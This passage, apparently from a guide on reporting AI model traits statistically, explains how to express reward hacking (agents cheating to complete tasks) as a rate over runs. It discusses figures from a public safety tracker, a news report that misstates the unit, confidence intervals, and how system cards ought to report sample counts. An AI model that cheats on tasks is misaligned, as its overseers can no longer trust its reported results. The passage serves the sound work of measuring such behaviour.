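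For a simulated survey, the whole distribution of answers matters, and an average gives very little information. For advice, the most useful number is the probability that two people receive conflicting answers. For rare and serious harm, it is how often the harm occurs, reported with an upper limit on that frequency.

### Reporting a trait as a frequency

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete a task, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6 percent. A rate like this describes a model better than "honest" or "dishonest" because it has a stated unit and allows for behavior that varies from run to run.

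The unit is easy to get wrong when repeating a result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, describes the same figures as percentages of scenarios rather than runs. A model that cheated in one out of five runs of every scenario would have cheated in 20 percent of runs but 100 percent of scenarios.

Faisal also reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If each of the 25 scenarios had exactly five graded runs, every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. Since 4.1 is not, at least some scenarios must have had a different number of graded runs. The interval includes scores half as high and nearly twice as high, so small differences in rank between the leading models mean little.

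An average cheating rate of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats every time in one scenario out of 25, or that it cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A developer could fix the first problem by finding the scenario. The second would be much harder to reproduce, and five runs of a scenario would all be clean 82 percent of the time, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the problem is absent. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, which should help to distinguish the two cases. A rate over runs also doesn't measure how coherent each run was, because an agent that cheats once and then reports it honestly counts the same as one that cheats throughout.

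Faisal notes that most safety data comes from the developers themselves. They publish much of it in *system cards*, documents released with new models that describe the models' test performance. When a card describes a model's character or quotes what it says about itself, readers need to know how many independent samples the description is based on and how many of them contained the trait or statement. Without both numbers, readers can't tell whether a striking quotation came from one response in 300 or from all of them.

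An entry for the cautious assistant, with an invented average, might read: "The assistant's average caution was 6.2 out of 10 over 20 questions (standard error 0.23), based on 600 responses at the default temperature in new conversations. Two passages typically differed by 0.8 within one response, 1.3 between separate responses to the same prompt, and 1.4 between responses to different wordings of the same question. A model judge scored each passage separately."
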